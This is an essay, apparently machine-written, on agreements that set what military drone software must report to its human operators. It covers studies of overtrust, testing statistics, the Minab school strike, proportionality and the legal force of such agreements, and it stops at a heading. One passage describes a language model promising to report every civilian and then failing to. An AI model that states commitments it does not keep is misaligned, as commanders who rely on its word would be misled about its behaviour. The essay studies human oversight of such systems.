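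The researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts, not other doctors, and the non-experts had not had to deal with a shortage of beds. Participants said afterwards that the software's explanations of its advice were useful, but they barely used them under time pressure. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read". Seven participants are too few to show how common this behaviour is, but the study revealed a mistake that designers could prevent. A soldier who sees "enemy, 70 per cent" may assume that the number reflects the judgement of experienced analysts. A short note on where the software learned to recognise enemies, and whether that place resembled this one, would give her a better idea of how reliable the number is.

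The health professionals also felt less in control and less responsible when the consequences of their decisions appeared much later. The drone team faces a similar delay, since headquarters may act on its labels hours after the team has gone to bed. Headquarters could counteract this effect by telling the team what happened to the people it labelled.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a later study, concludes that participants trusted such recommendations too much. In the first of its two experiments, 135 students tried to tell enemies from civilians on simulated drone flights to 12 destinations. At each destination they saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, or about five seconds in total. The task resembles the drone team's more closely than hospital triage does. But people who get only a glimpse have little reason to trust what they saw, and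 an operator who can replay the video may be harder to sway.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on soldiers. It studied 62 US military cadets with an average age of 19. For three months, each cadet worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser that helped to gather intelligence and check targets. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers (about 4 million deaths).

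The cadets first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. When the adviser next recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed again, with 16 returning to their first answer. The robot adviser was about as influential as the human one, changing 49 per cent of the first answers compared with 48 per cent.

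The advice put a different emphasis on facts the cadets already had, which suggests that the choice among the four ethical displays described earlier could change a soldier's decisions. However, every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered again without advice, so some may have changed their minds because they had to answer twice. The dilemma was also very different from a drone operator's daily work.

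One common safeguard is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The Dutch naval systems described earlier did something similar by keeping the officer's assessment separate from the software's. This does not stop the machine from influencing people, since the cadets had all recorded an answer first and about half still changed it. But the record lets a team leader see afterwards that the operator first labelled a man as a farmer and changed this after the software classified him as a fighter. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values at the same time, which for the drone team would mean putting the danger to civilians and the danger to its own troops on one screen, in the same type size.

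Explanations can also make people more willing to take charge. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which 72 civilians supervised simulated firefighting robots. Each robot estimated how morally sensitive a decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. One robot left decisions above 3.5 to the participant, while a more independent one did so only above 5. Participants could always take a decision back from the robot. A third saw only the robot's estimate and its basic reasons for allocating the decision. Another third also saw how much each feature of the situation, such as the temperature, had contributed to the estimate. The rest saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option instead.

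People who saw the consequences took back more decisions from the robot. With the more independent robot, the difference grew once a decision's sensitivity passed 4.1, about the point where people in an earlier survey became uncomfortable with a robot deciding. So the explanation seems to have prompted them to step in at roughly the right moments. But explanations were only weakly associated with behaviour overall, and they did not significantly raise a combined score for human control, though making the robot less independent did raise it.

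A list of consequences therefore looks more useful to a drone operator than a chart of what influenced the software. A message such as "If you label him a threat, headquarters may strike. Two children are 30 metres away" would show her why the choice matters. But the researchers wrote the consequences for the firefighting simulation by hand, knowing how it worked. Software used over a real village would have to predict the consequences, and could leave out the most important one.

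### Three measures and eight soldiers

An operator's opinion of a display is a poor guide to whether it works. The health professionals, for example, praised explanations they had hardly read. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore propose three measures for testing a human-machine team in the laboratory.

*Experienced control* is how far people feel in control, which researchers can measure with questionnaires and interviews. *Moral ability* is whether the person who decides has enough expertise, time and situation awareness to make the right decision and understand its moral implications. The third measure, *values evaluation*, is whether the team's behaviour fits the person's moral values. Researchers cannot observe those values directly, so they ask team members afterwards whether they found their decisions ethically appropriate.

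The reason for having all three measures is that they can give different results. An operator may feel fully in control because her tablet has not shown her the family in the warehouse. Her experienced control is then high, but her moral ability is low. If she never learns about the family, she will probably also approve of the team's decisions in hindsight.

None of the three measures directly tests whether the team obeyed the law. The 2021 triage study had proposed a similar set that included compliance with ethical guidelines, which it defined to include laws and rules of engagement. That measure should be restored for teams bound by IHL, because a soldier can feel in control, know the facts and approve of the result, yet still have broken the rule on precautions. A legal adviser who reviews the recording would notice such a violation.

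The trial with eight soldiers mentioned above put some of this into practice. In the scenario, an explosion has damaged a block of flats and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team of three soldiers and five robots searches for victims, while a similar team secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. The researchers wanted to see how the soldiers reacted when a robot was in view, when it was out of sight, when it searched a house partly by itself, when it helped to assess the injured, and when the network failed.

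Two of the soldiers' complaints concern what a machine should report. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They also found it hard to tell friend from foe, and could not be sure whether a robot in front of them was hostile. Their wish to know more is consistent with their reluctance to approve many of the robots' actions, because they don't have to respond to a status display as they would to a request for approval. A small map showing the robot's position and current task would keep them informed without giving them more to approve. The researchers added requirements for the next design that cover both awareness of the robots and a limit on communication.

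A week later the soldiers came back for a workshop on values. They went through the scenario again and named what mattered to them in the mission, the robot and their cooperation with it. One said that care should always come before speed. When asked to weigh the troops' safety against that of civilians, another said that anyone unwilling to put soldiers at risk might as well have stayed at home. They wanted robots to assist and people to remain responsible, and they expected trust to take longer to build than to lose.

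They also noticed that the robot's camera is about 70 centimetres above the ground, while a standing adult sees from about 180. The robot could therefore walk past a victim lying on a table and correctly report that it had detected nobody. A questionnaire about feelings would probably have missed this problem. A trial with eight people is useful for finding such problems, but this one did not measure how many facts the soldiers knew or compare one display with another, so it cannot show that any design works.

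### Asking operators what they know

Moral ability is the most important measure for a reporting duty, and the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is an established way to test part of it. Researchers list what the operator needs to know, then pause a simulation and ask her about it. Her score is the share of questions she answers correctly. Verhagen used SAGAT in the firefighting experiment, pausing each task twice to ask eight questions about the situation and the robot.

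The drone team already has a list of reportable facts, so writing the questions is easy. A tester might switch off the tablet and ask where the man with the raised hands is (perception), when somebody last had a view of the warehouse door (comprehension), and who is likely to be in the street at ten (projection). The tester could also ask what the drone will do if nobody acknowledges its next report, because an operator who misunderstands the machine may draw the wrong conclusion when it sends nothing.

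An average score can be misleading. An operator who answers 15 out of 16 questions correctly scores 94 per cent, but the one wrong answer may be about the family. Testers should report results separately for each kind of fact and set a higher standard for the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful. They should also vary the questions, or operators will memorise whatever the last test asked about.

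Operators may know a fact without using it, so testers should also see what they do when the software is wrong. Verhagen proposes two rates that separate missed interventions from unnecessary ones, which a single accuracy figure would combine. The hit rate is the share of necessary interventions that the operator makes, and the true discovery rate is the share of her interventions that were necessary. Suppose 20 of the software's labels are wrong, and the operator corrects 15 of them but also changes 10 labels that were right. Her hit rate is 75 per cent, and the five errors she left uncorrected suggest over-reliance. Her true discovery rate is 60 per cent, and the ten unnecessary changes suggest under-reliance.

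The numbers do not show why she let five errors through. She may have had too many messages to read, or she may not have realised that the labels mattered. Interviews after the simulation can reveal the reason, which determines the remedy. Verhagen illustrates this with a method that scores several aspects of control and takes the lowest score as the overall result. An overloaded operator scores 0 for interacting with the robot but at least 3 for every other aspect that depends on her. An inexperienced operator scores 2 for interacting with the robot, for understanding it and for understanding her own responsibility. The overloaded operator has the worse overall result, 0 against 2, but may be easier to help, because fewer messages could solve her only problem, while the inexperienced operator needs training.

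Using the lowest score as the overall score is sensible for a legal duty, since having plenty of time does not make up for not knowing who is in the building. But it also makes progress hard to see. In the firefighting experiment, people's understanding of the robot determined the overall score in about 39 per cent of cases, more often than any other aspect. In those cases, improving another aspect would not have changed the overall score. This may be partly why explaining consequences changed what people did without significantly raising their overall score.

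### How many tests a guarantee needs

Designers who say that an agreement *ensures* delivery of the facts are making a claim about a rate, and a rate needs a number of tests to support it. Call a run clean if the fact reached the right person in time. If the true delivery rate is *r*, the chance of *n* clean runs in succession is *r*^*n*, provided the runs are independent. To find the lowest rate that *n* clean runs can support at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

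*r* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For eight clean runs, the formula gives 0.69. A team whose drone delivered the fact in all eight runs can therefore claim only that it delivers the fact more than about 69 per cent of the time. A system that fails three times in ten would still pass such a test about 6 per cent of the time. Solving the formula for the number of runs gives how many clean runs a stronger claim requires.

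| Claimed delivery rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If one run fails, the team needs a longer test, with 473 runs in total, to claim 99 per cent. Even at 99 per cent, if the drone has 50 facts to report each day, it will fail to deliver one of them every two days on average.

How much work 299 runs take depends on what counts as delivering a fact. If the fact only has to reach the tablet, engineers can replay recorded flights through the software and finish overnight. If the operator must also be able to answer a question about the fact, each run needs a person, and 299 runs at 20 minutes each take about 100 hours. One operator can't do them all, because the result would describe only that operator. Ten operators with 30 runs each would be better, although 30 runs by the same person still provide less information than 30 runs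 by different people.

If a drone delivers 299 reports in clear weather, that is little evidence of how it will perform in fog. To claim 99 per cent in daylight, at night, in rain and with a weak radio link, the team needs 299 clean runs in each condition, or 1,196 altogether. After a major software update, the team has to start again, at least for the functions the update affects.

In the earlier example, only 1 image in 100 showed civilians, so testers would need almost 30,000 images to include 299 that did. They could make the test much shorter by showing a civilian in every second image, but the operator would then expect them. She would also see far fewer false alerts for each correct one, so she would have less reason to stop paying attention. One compromise is to test the software on many recorded images and have operators work some long, realistic shifts in which almost nothing happens.

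Few programmes could test every clause this thoroughly. The team should spend most of its testing time on reports of possible civilians, surrender and gaps in observation, and accept weaker evidence for reports about the battery. It should then state the rate that its tests support, such as "at least 95 per cent in daylight, untested in fog", rather than write "ensures", so that a commander can plan around the machine's limits.

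### Certifying the team

A test of this kind assesses people, equipment and rules together, so armed forces have to decide what to certify. Many of the results above depended on the operator. A detector that is useful to an operator who checks 59 alerts an hour is dangerous with one who has given up after 12. Certifying the drone alone, as a manufacturer would probably prefer, would not account for this difference.

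Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* lists six dimensions of human control from earlier NATO work: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. An engineer can check from the design whether the tablet has a button that recalls the drone, but nobody can tell from it whether a tired corporal understands the situation. Boardman and McNeish also describe "nominal" control, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has no real influence. A drone that passes every technical test could still be used this way.

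NATO's most recent work supports looking at the whole team. The research group HFM-330 studied meaningful human control for about four years, and its report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, came out in December 2025. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), the group concluded that control belongs to a complex system of people and technology, not to a single feature of a machine, and needs attention throughout the system's life. The group found no universal solution. Its report offers 17 methods, which Nordic Defence Sector describes as ranging from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and training for organisations. A "bowtie" model shows how the methods relate, from the individual user up to society.

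The seventeen methods do not yet provide a standard that a team can pass or fail. After a symposium on human control in information warfare, the NATO Science and Technology Organization still called for robust ways to measure that control. Until those exist, whoever issues a certificate has to choose the tests and justify that choice.

The AutoPractices Project recommends testing whether the intended users have all the information they need and can use it to make lawful decisions, including in unusual cases. Independent experts should repeat the tests, because results from a vendor, or even an ally, are not enough. Lawyers, ethicists and operators should take part alongside engineers. The project also warns against working through a legal checklist just to get a product delivered, and says testers should be free to conclude that nobody should deploy the system. These recommendations are based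 on experts' experience, not on experiments comparing forces with and without them, but most would be a small burden compared with the harm from a mistaken strike.

One objection to certifying teams is that soldiers change posts, so a certificate naming two particular people would lapse whenever one of them went on leave. Aviation regulators address this reasonably by approving the aircraft and separately qualifying pilots for that type. The drone team's certificate could cover a drone model, a software version, a tablet layout, a working agreement and a type of terrain, for use by anyone with a specified qualification. But two qualified soldiers who have never worked together may each assume that the other has radioed headquarters. A replacement operator should therefore first complete a short simulated mission with her new team leader, including at least one report of a possible civilian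 that she has to pass on.

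## What a kept agreement does not guarantee

Suppose headquarters orders a strike and, according to the log, the drone team kept every clause of its working agreement. This establishes only that the drone sent the required reports and that the soldiers passed them on in time. For the decision to be lawful, several other things have to go right, some before the report and some after it.

### Five steps at 95 per cent

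For a fact to influence a decision, the drone's sensors have to capture it, the software has to classify it correctly, the drone has to report it, a person has to understand the report, and the decision-maker has to act on it. Suppose that each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and that a failure at one step has no connection with a failure at another. The chance that all five succeed is then

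0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

or about 77 per cent. The table follows 1,000 facts through the five steps.

| Step | Facts lost | Facts left | Did the drone keep its reporting duty for the lost facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensed | 50 | 950 | Yes, because nothing triggered the duty |
| Classified | 47 | 903 | Yes, for the same reason |
| Reported | 46 | 857 | No |
| Understood | 42 | 815 | Yes |
| Acted on | 41 | 774 | Yes |

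The drone does everything the agreement requires for 180 of the 226 lost facts, or about four in five, and breaks its duty for the other 46. Even if it never failed to report, the overall rate would rise only to 81 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, every step would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

Most decisions also depend on more than one fact. A decision to strike might depend on who a man is, what he is doing, who is near him and when the drone last recorded him. If each fact independently has a 77 per cent chance of affecting the decision as it should, all four will do so about 35 per cent of the time.

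One weak step can lower the result much further. According to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the US military's targeting software, correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. If classification succeeds 60 per cent of the time and each of the other four steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 49 per cent of the time. If classification succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the chain succeeds 24 per cent of the time. Bloomberg published the Maven figures in 2024, and newer software may do much better.

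These rates measure whether a fact had its proper effect, which is not quite the same as whether the decision was lawful. Headquarters might never learn that a family is in a warehouse, but cancel the strike because of cloud cover. Or it might do everything feasible to check the building, find nothing, and lawfully order a strike that kills the family.

### When failures have a common cause

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the steps fail independently, and they often don't. Fog hides people from the camera, makes the software less accurate, and leaves the operator with a grey picture that she can't use to check the camera or the software.

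Suppose a chain has five steps. On 90 days out of 100, conditions are good and each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time. On the other ten, conditions are bad and each step succeeds 59 per cent of the time. Each step averages 95 per cent overall. The whole chain succeeds 95 per cent of the time on a good day but only 7 per cent on a bad one. Its average is 86 per cent, which is better than the 77 per cent found by multiplying the five averages together, but a commander who relied on it to plan a mission in fog would badly overestimate the chance of success. Depending on how the failures overlap, five steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time can give an overall success rate anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent.

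Multiplying the rates still works if each rate counts only the cases in which all earlier steps succeeded. Testers can obtain those rates only by running the whole chain under stated conditions. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* similarly recommends asking whether a system is reliable for a particular task and user, instead of giving it a single score.

Shared causes of error do the most damage when people rely on a second check. If two reviewers each miss 5 per cent of errors independently, both will miss the same error once in 400 cases. If they work from the same outdated file, both may miss it once in 20.

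Something similar seems to have happened before a strike on 28 February 2026 that hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault. The school was once part of a naval base, but satellite images show a wall between the two from 2015 and separate school entrances by early 2016. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that nobody had adequately updated the military's record of the site, and that the error passed through the targeting process.

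Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite images with older ones. Adding more reviewers with the same information would have done very little to protect the children at the school.

Semafor's sources blame people for the strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) agrees that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that it brought that intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it. Both accounts can be right, since people left the record out of date and faster software gave others less time to notice.

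### Accurate reports of bad data

As Minab illustrates, a machine can pass on exactly the information it has and still mislead people, which is a general objection to relying on reporting duties. If a database lists a clinic as a barracks, a drone that reports "Barracks, according to site database" is accurately reporting a false entry.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of missiles designed to destroy radar stations. They generally home in on the strongest radio source in front of them and cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If both are present, the missile may hit the civilian one while working exactly as designed. The article blames whoever chose to use the missile there. By the same reasoning, a commander who relies on a drone's labels needs to know where they are likely to be wrong.

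Deception is harder to allow for than ordinary error. An adversary may hide things from the camera, make them look like something else, or corrupt the information the software uses. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. A test measures the software's accuracy on cases the testers chose, but in war the adversary chooses many of the cases. If software recognises 90 per cent of vehicles in a test and the adversary works out what the other 10 per cent have in common, the rate in the field could fall sharply without any change to the software.

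An agreement can also require the machine to report how good its evidence is, including the age of any database record. A report such as "Naval base, record 11 years old, camera shows playground" would give a commander a strong reason to stop. The Decoder describes a related proposal from targeting experts, who hope that automated checks against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Semafor reports that a fair amount of public information showed a school at the Minab site, so such a check could have found it.

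How much this would have helped depends on where the information was lost, and news reports describe several failures. T24's *Pentagon’un eski veri tabanı facia getirdi* (2026) reported that nobody had entered critical intelligence into the targeting system. According to The Decoder, the military missed a note that one of its targets was a school. Σγούρδου (2026), summarising CNN's reporting for HuffPost Greece, wrote that military personnel ignored warnings about old information in the database. These accounts may all be true, because an official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

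If people did ignore warnings, a clause requiring the machine to show the age of its data would not have been enough. The agreement would also have to specify what happens after a warning, for example by forbidding the team leader to send headquarters a label based on an old record until someone has looked at a picture taken that day. Cross-checking against a public map has limits too, because the map may contain the same mistake and an adversary may be able to alter it.

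### The same facts, different judgements

Even if all the relevant information reaches the commander and is correct, applying the rule of proportionality still requires the commander to compare expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, which have no common unit.

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, studied how reliably people make this comparison. The Israel Democracy Institute reports a sample of 289 academic experts from 11 countries and 234 military officers, alongside non-experts. The researchers tested whether experts agreed with one another, and whether people's answers responded to relevant factors and resisted bias. Experts and officers responded well to relevant factors, unlike laypeople. But a follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, reports that the study's experts could not reasonably agree on how many civilian deaths were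 acceptable as a side effect of attacking a lawful target. It concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance.

The result is partly encouraging for working agreements, because delivering the relevant facts is worthwhile if officers respond to them. But officers who have the same facts may still disagree, as in the rooftop case, so delivering the facts does not show that the order was right. The law allows some disagreement between reasonable commanders, though it still rules out some answers. As Devitt notes, commanders have to determine for themselves what is proportionate, and they are judged under international case law against the standard of a "reasonable military commander".

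Software could compare expected civilian deaths with a fixed limit to try to reduce the disagreement, but this would be an inadequate substitute for the proportionality rule because it leaves out the military advantage. Harm that is excessive to destroy one supply truck may not be excessive to stop a missile aimed at a city. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models make military decisions, takes its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm from a US military concept called the Non-combatant Casualty Value. A threshold is convenient for a test because a model's choice either exceeds it or doesn't.

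*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) includes both sides of the comparison. It simulates an operator and an AI system assessing proportionality together, with human expertise set at 0.50 and the AI's competence at 0.40. In this model, military advantage depends partly on authority, a variable that describes the team. During the simulation, military advantage falls below zero while expected civilian harm stays high. But the real advantage of destroying a bridge does not depend on how a team divides its authority. Treating it as if it did may be an acceptable simplification in a study of teamwork. If the same score appeared on a commander's screen, the assumption would affect a decision about people's lives, and the commander would probably not know about it.

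Even a sensible estimate of civilian deaths can leave out information the commander needs. Suppose one strike would certainly kill three civilians, while another has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 30 people on a passing bus and would otherwise kill nobody. The expected number of deaths is three in both cases, so a commander who sees only that number cannot tell that waiting for the bus to pass might remove the danger from the second strike. The rule on precautions would generally require the commander to wait if the delay were feasible.

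*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) offers a sensible compromise in which software handles the principles that designers can turn into metrics, and the commander assesses the others before choosing a course of action. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) similarly says people must consider a system's results in light of the current situation and weigh detected threats against the risks of responding to them.

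The compromise works less well if the commander sees the metrics first. If software has already ranked ten options by what it can measure, a busy commander may look only at the top two and miss the one that best satisfies the principles the software can't measure. An agreement could require the software to list the options without ranking them and to show the range of possible harm as well as the average. The commander could also write down the expected military advantage before seeing any estimate of civilian harm, which would make it harder to inflate the advantage afterwards to justify the strike.

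### Reasons that no clause names

A strike can satisfy every rule and still be one that a decent person would not carry out. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, stress that IHL permits force against lawful targets but never requires it. They discuss an incident that George Orwell described from the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier, probably carrying a message, ran along the top of a trench in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because he had come to shoot at Fascists and a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature".

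Shany and Shereshevsky use such cases to argue against autonomous weapons, even ones that follow the law better than soldiers do. Such a weapon might attack every lawful target it found, whereas a soldier can always decline to shoot. They value this ability to choose differently, even on a whim, because it leaves the person in the gunsight some hope. Their argument does not depend on soldiers being compassionate, and they acknowledge that anger and cruelty also influence soldiers.

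This is a problem for anyone who uses the law to decide which facts a machine should report. A designer who lists only the facts that could change whether an attack is lawful will leave out that the soldier was holding up his trousers. The drone might report "enemy soldier, running, possibly a messenger", which covers everything the rule of distinction requires. Anyone at headquarters who received only that report would not have Orwell's reason to hold fire.

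Shany and Shereshevsky themselves give the strongest reply. They think their argument does not apply directly to decision support systems, because a commander may defer to software on whether a target is lawful and still decide, for some other reason, not to attack. They consider this formal ability to choose enough, even under heavy pressure, and point out that the law holds soldiers criminally responsible for what they do under pressure. They also accept that an autonomous weapon might be justified despite the loss of choice if it greatly reduced suffering. A weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken part of their argument against autonomous weapons, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

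The reply holds for the drone team, because its software cannot attack and people still decide whether to. But the ability to refuse is less useful to a commander who sees only a red dot marked "threat". The agreement can help by requiring the team to send a short video with each label. It can also avoid terms such as "confirmed target", which suggest that the decision to attack has already been made.

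Video could provoke hatred as well as pity. However angry he is, a commander may not go beyond what the law allows, but he is free to do less out of mercy. An agreement can support that freedom without listing every reason for using it, which would be impossible.

### Can a machine be party to an agreement?

On one view, the machine's half of a working agreement is just a specification, because a machine cannot make a promise. Someone who makes a promise understands what they owe, could fail to do it, and has to answer to the other person if they fail. A drone does not understand the agreement's clauses and cannot answer to anyone. The robot in the TRADR project was a "debtor" only because its software listed it as one.

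Devitt instead starts from the premise that trust between people and AI in military operations can be contractual, and that the contract must be explicit. On this view, trusting a machine means believing that it will keep to a set of contracts, which place obligations on both the AI and its developer. Explicit terms let everyone see what they are supposed to rely on, and investigators can compare the machine's behaviour with those terms. Devitt writes as a philosopher and cognitive scientist, not a lawyer, and leaves the choice of legal instrument for later work.

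The contractual view is persuasive about trust but less so about obligation. A developer can owe something to an army, but saying that the AI owes it too adds nothing to saying that the AI is supposed to do it. As Devitt acknowledges, an autonomous system also cannot change its mind about the agreement, and this makes its behaviour less like keeping a promise.

A language model can produce the sentence "I will report every civilian I detect" and then fail to report one. The sentence sounds like a soldier's promise, which makes it easier to overlook the difference between stating a commitment and keeping it. A commander should give the sentence much less weight than test results.

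Keeping an agreement means something different for a human than for a machine. A human lookout who has promised to report people in a courtyard knows what the promise is for, so he will probably also mention a pram there, even if he can't see a baby. If his radio fails, he may run over with the message. A drone has kept its agreement if its output matches the terms, so if the terms say "person", it may keep the agreement without reporting the pram.

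The team can still use the word "agreement" if people back each of the machine's clauses with promises. For the clause on possible civilians, an engineer could promise that the installed software passed the agreed tests, a technician could promise that nobody has changed the threshold since, and the operator could promise to pass the reports on. The legal consequences of breaking these promises are a separate matter.

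### More than passing on information

Chiou and Lee accept that operators need the right information at the right time, but call improving information transfer a "relatively narrower problem" than working together well. In complex work, some people always know things that others don't, uncertainty remains, and people still face difficult decisions however much they have been told. More information can even make matters worse. Someone tired of making decisions may hand work to the machine, along with the feeling of being responsible for it.

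They propose that designers also aim for *responsivity*, the ability to anticipate needs and respond usefully in varied situations. Their project team grouped 15 known issues in working with machines under five criteria. The machine should have the resources for its task and make clear when it lacks them. It should anticipate a person's needs, including by noticing when she has missed a signal. The division of tasks should be clear, and the machine should monitor changes in its surroundings. It should also put shared goals, such as the commander's, before those of the person working with it.

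The criterion about missed signals would be a real improvement for the drone team. Under clause 2 of the invented agreement, the system responds only if nobody acknowledges a report. A more responsive system might detect that the operator had acknowledged six reports in four seconds, too quickly to have read them, and show the most important one again.

The criterion about shared goals could be dangerous. Suppose the commander wants a label by nine o'clock and the operator wants another look at the building. A machine that put the commander's goal first might hurry the operator, although her delay could keep the strike lawful. An agreement should therefore guarantee the operator time to verify a target, no matter who is waiting for the label.

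Chiou and Lee are right that a reporting duty covers only part of teamwork, but their alternative is at an early stage. Their literature search found 2,981 articles, of which they selected 315 for full review, and they have found substantial support for all five criteria. They still had to turn the criteria into a scoring tool and test it with people. Until they do, a commander can check whether a report arrived within five seconds much more easily than whether a machine was responsive. The narrower problem of reporting is also far from solved. At Minab, information existed that a building was a school, but it did not stop the strike.

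### A conditional assurance

A team can still make a useful claim about its agreement, such as the rate at which reports reached the tablet in daylight tests with a working radio link. A lawful decision depends on further conditions, and the team can assign someone to check each one.

| Condition | Who can check it | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The camera had a view of the whole site | The operator | Report which parts nobody has seen |
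| The records are recent, and an independent source agrees with them | Intelligence staff | Get a new picture before using the label |
| The operator has read and understood the report | The team leader, by asking her to describe the scene | Go through the report together |
| Headquarters has the facts behind the label | The team leader, by asking headquarters to repeat them | Send the facts again |
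| The commander has personally weighed the expected harm against the advantage | A legal adviser | Postpone the decision |

The commander needs to know about a failed condition early enough before the strike to respond. If the radio link drops at 08:40, the team's claim no longer covers anything after that. Headquarters then knows that a strike at 09:00 would rely on a 20-minute-old picture, and it can delay the strike or find another way to look.

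## Legal force, and responsibility when facts do not arrive

If a condition fails and nobody notices until after the strike, investigators will ask who should have known what, and when. The working agreement is one of the first documents they will request, and its weight depends on what kind of document it is.

### An instruction, with limits

A working agreement gets its legal force from whoever approves it. Once an officer with authority over the team orders the soldiers to follow it, it becomes an instruction, and a soldier who ignores it may face discipline under military law. It is not a treaty, because only states and international organisations can make those, and it is hardly a contract, because a machine cannot be a party to one.

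An officer's instruction cannot lower a duty under IHL. Suppose the agreement let the drone skip reporting civilians inside any compound that headquarters had declared hostile. The civilians would keep their protection, headquarters would still have to do everything feasible to verify its targets, and the clause would not excuse anyone from responsibility.

An agreement can add duties, though. If it requires a drone to report a civilian within five seconds and the drone takes nine, the agreement has been broken but the law has not, because IHL sets no such deadline. The clause is still evidence of what the force considered practicable, so its lawyers will struggle to argue later that reporting was not feasible. That gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep agreements vague, but a weak one, because a court can also ask why the force chose not to require a fact to be reported when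 it could have.

The tests of working agreements described earlier involved firefighters and simulations, not military units on operations. Armed forces already have procedures that serve part of the same purpose. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent so the commander can correct misunderstandings. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission, including the risks and how they will coordinate with other units. Army lawyers also review the rules of engagement. A force could adopt working agreements without new law by adding them to the back brief. The operator would tell the commander which facts the drone will and, more usefully, won't report.

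The log that comes with an agreement can show that a message appeared on the tablet at 05:40, which threshold applied and who had approved that threshold, but not whether the operator understood the message. The force under investigation also holds the log. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists classification, proprietary secrets and missing documentation among the obstacles to finding out how a system produced its output. An agreement should therefore specify who keeps the log, for how long, and which investigators may read it.

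### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The drone team's machine is unarmed, and lawyers can disagree about whether software that labels people is a "means or method of warfare". Since a label can lead to a strike, a careful state would review the software anyway.

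Legal reviewers have to make assumptions about how soldiers will use a machine, and they can base these on a working agreement. A detector that misses one civilian in ten may be acceptable for a team that also watches the video, but not for one that looks only at alerts. The review can also supply facts for the agreement. Human Rights Watch describes legal review as one important way to find out how a system will perform, which attackers need to know to anticipate the effects of an attack. The briefing warns that when testing lags behind adoption, both legal reviews and decisions in the field lack adequate information, and that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another.

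A state may review a drone once and then use it under dozens of agreements. Raising the reporting threshold from 20 to 60 per cent changes which civilians the operator hears about, even though the drone itself is the same. Reviewers could deal with this by approving a range of thresholds, for example up to 20 per cent, and requiring a new review for anything higher. The legal adviser on a mission could then approve changes within that range without repeating the review.

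### National policies

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and the phrase does not itself require a person to approve each attack. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, nevertheless reads the directive as keeping people either involved in the decision or able to intervene, with room for more autonomy later. The drone team's machine is unarmed, so the directive does not treat it as an autonomous weapon.

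The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry issued a directive on AI in 2024. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes such documents as promising early steps, but also cites a critic who called the directive "a doctrine of process, not prohibition" and objected that it treats civilian deaths as a matter of trade-offs.

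The terms "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" leave people at lower levels with the difficult task of deciding what judgement the operator must exercise and which facts she needs for it. A working agreement can record those decisions. The criticism of the British directive also applies to working agreements.

### The UN talks

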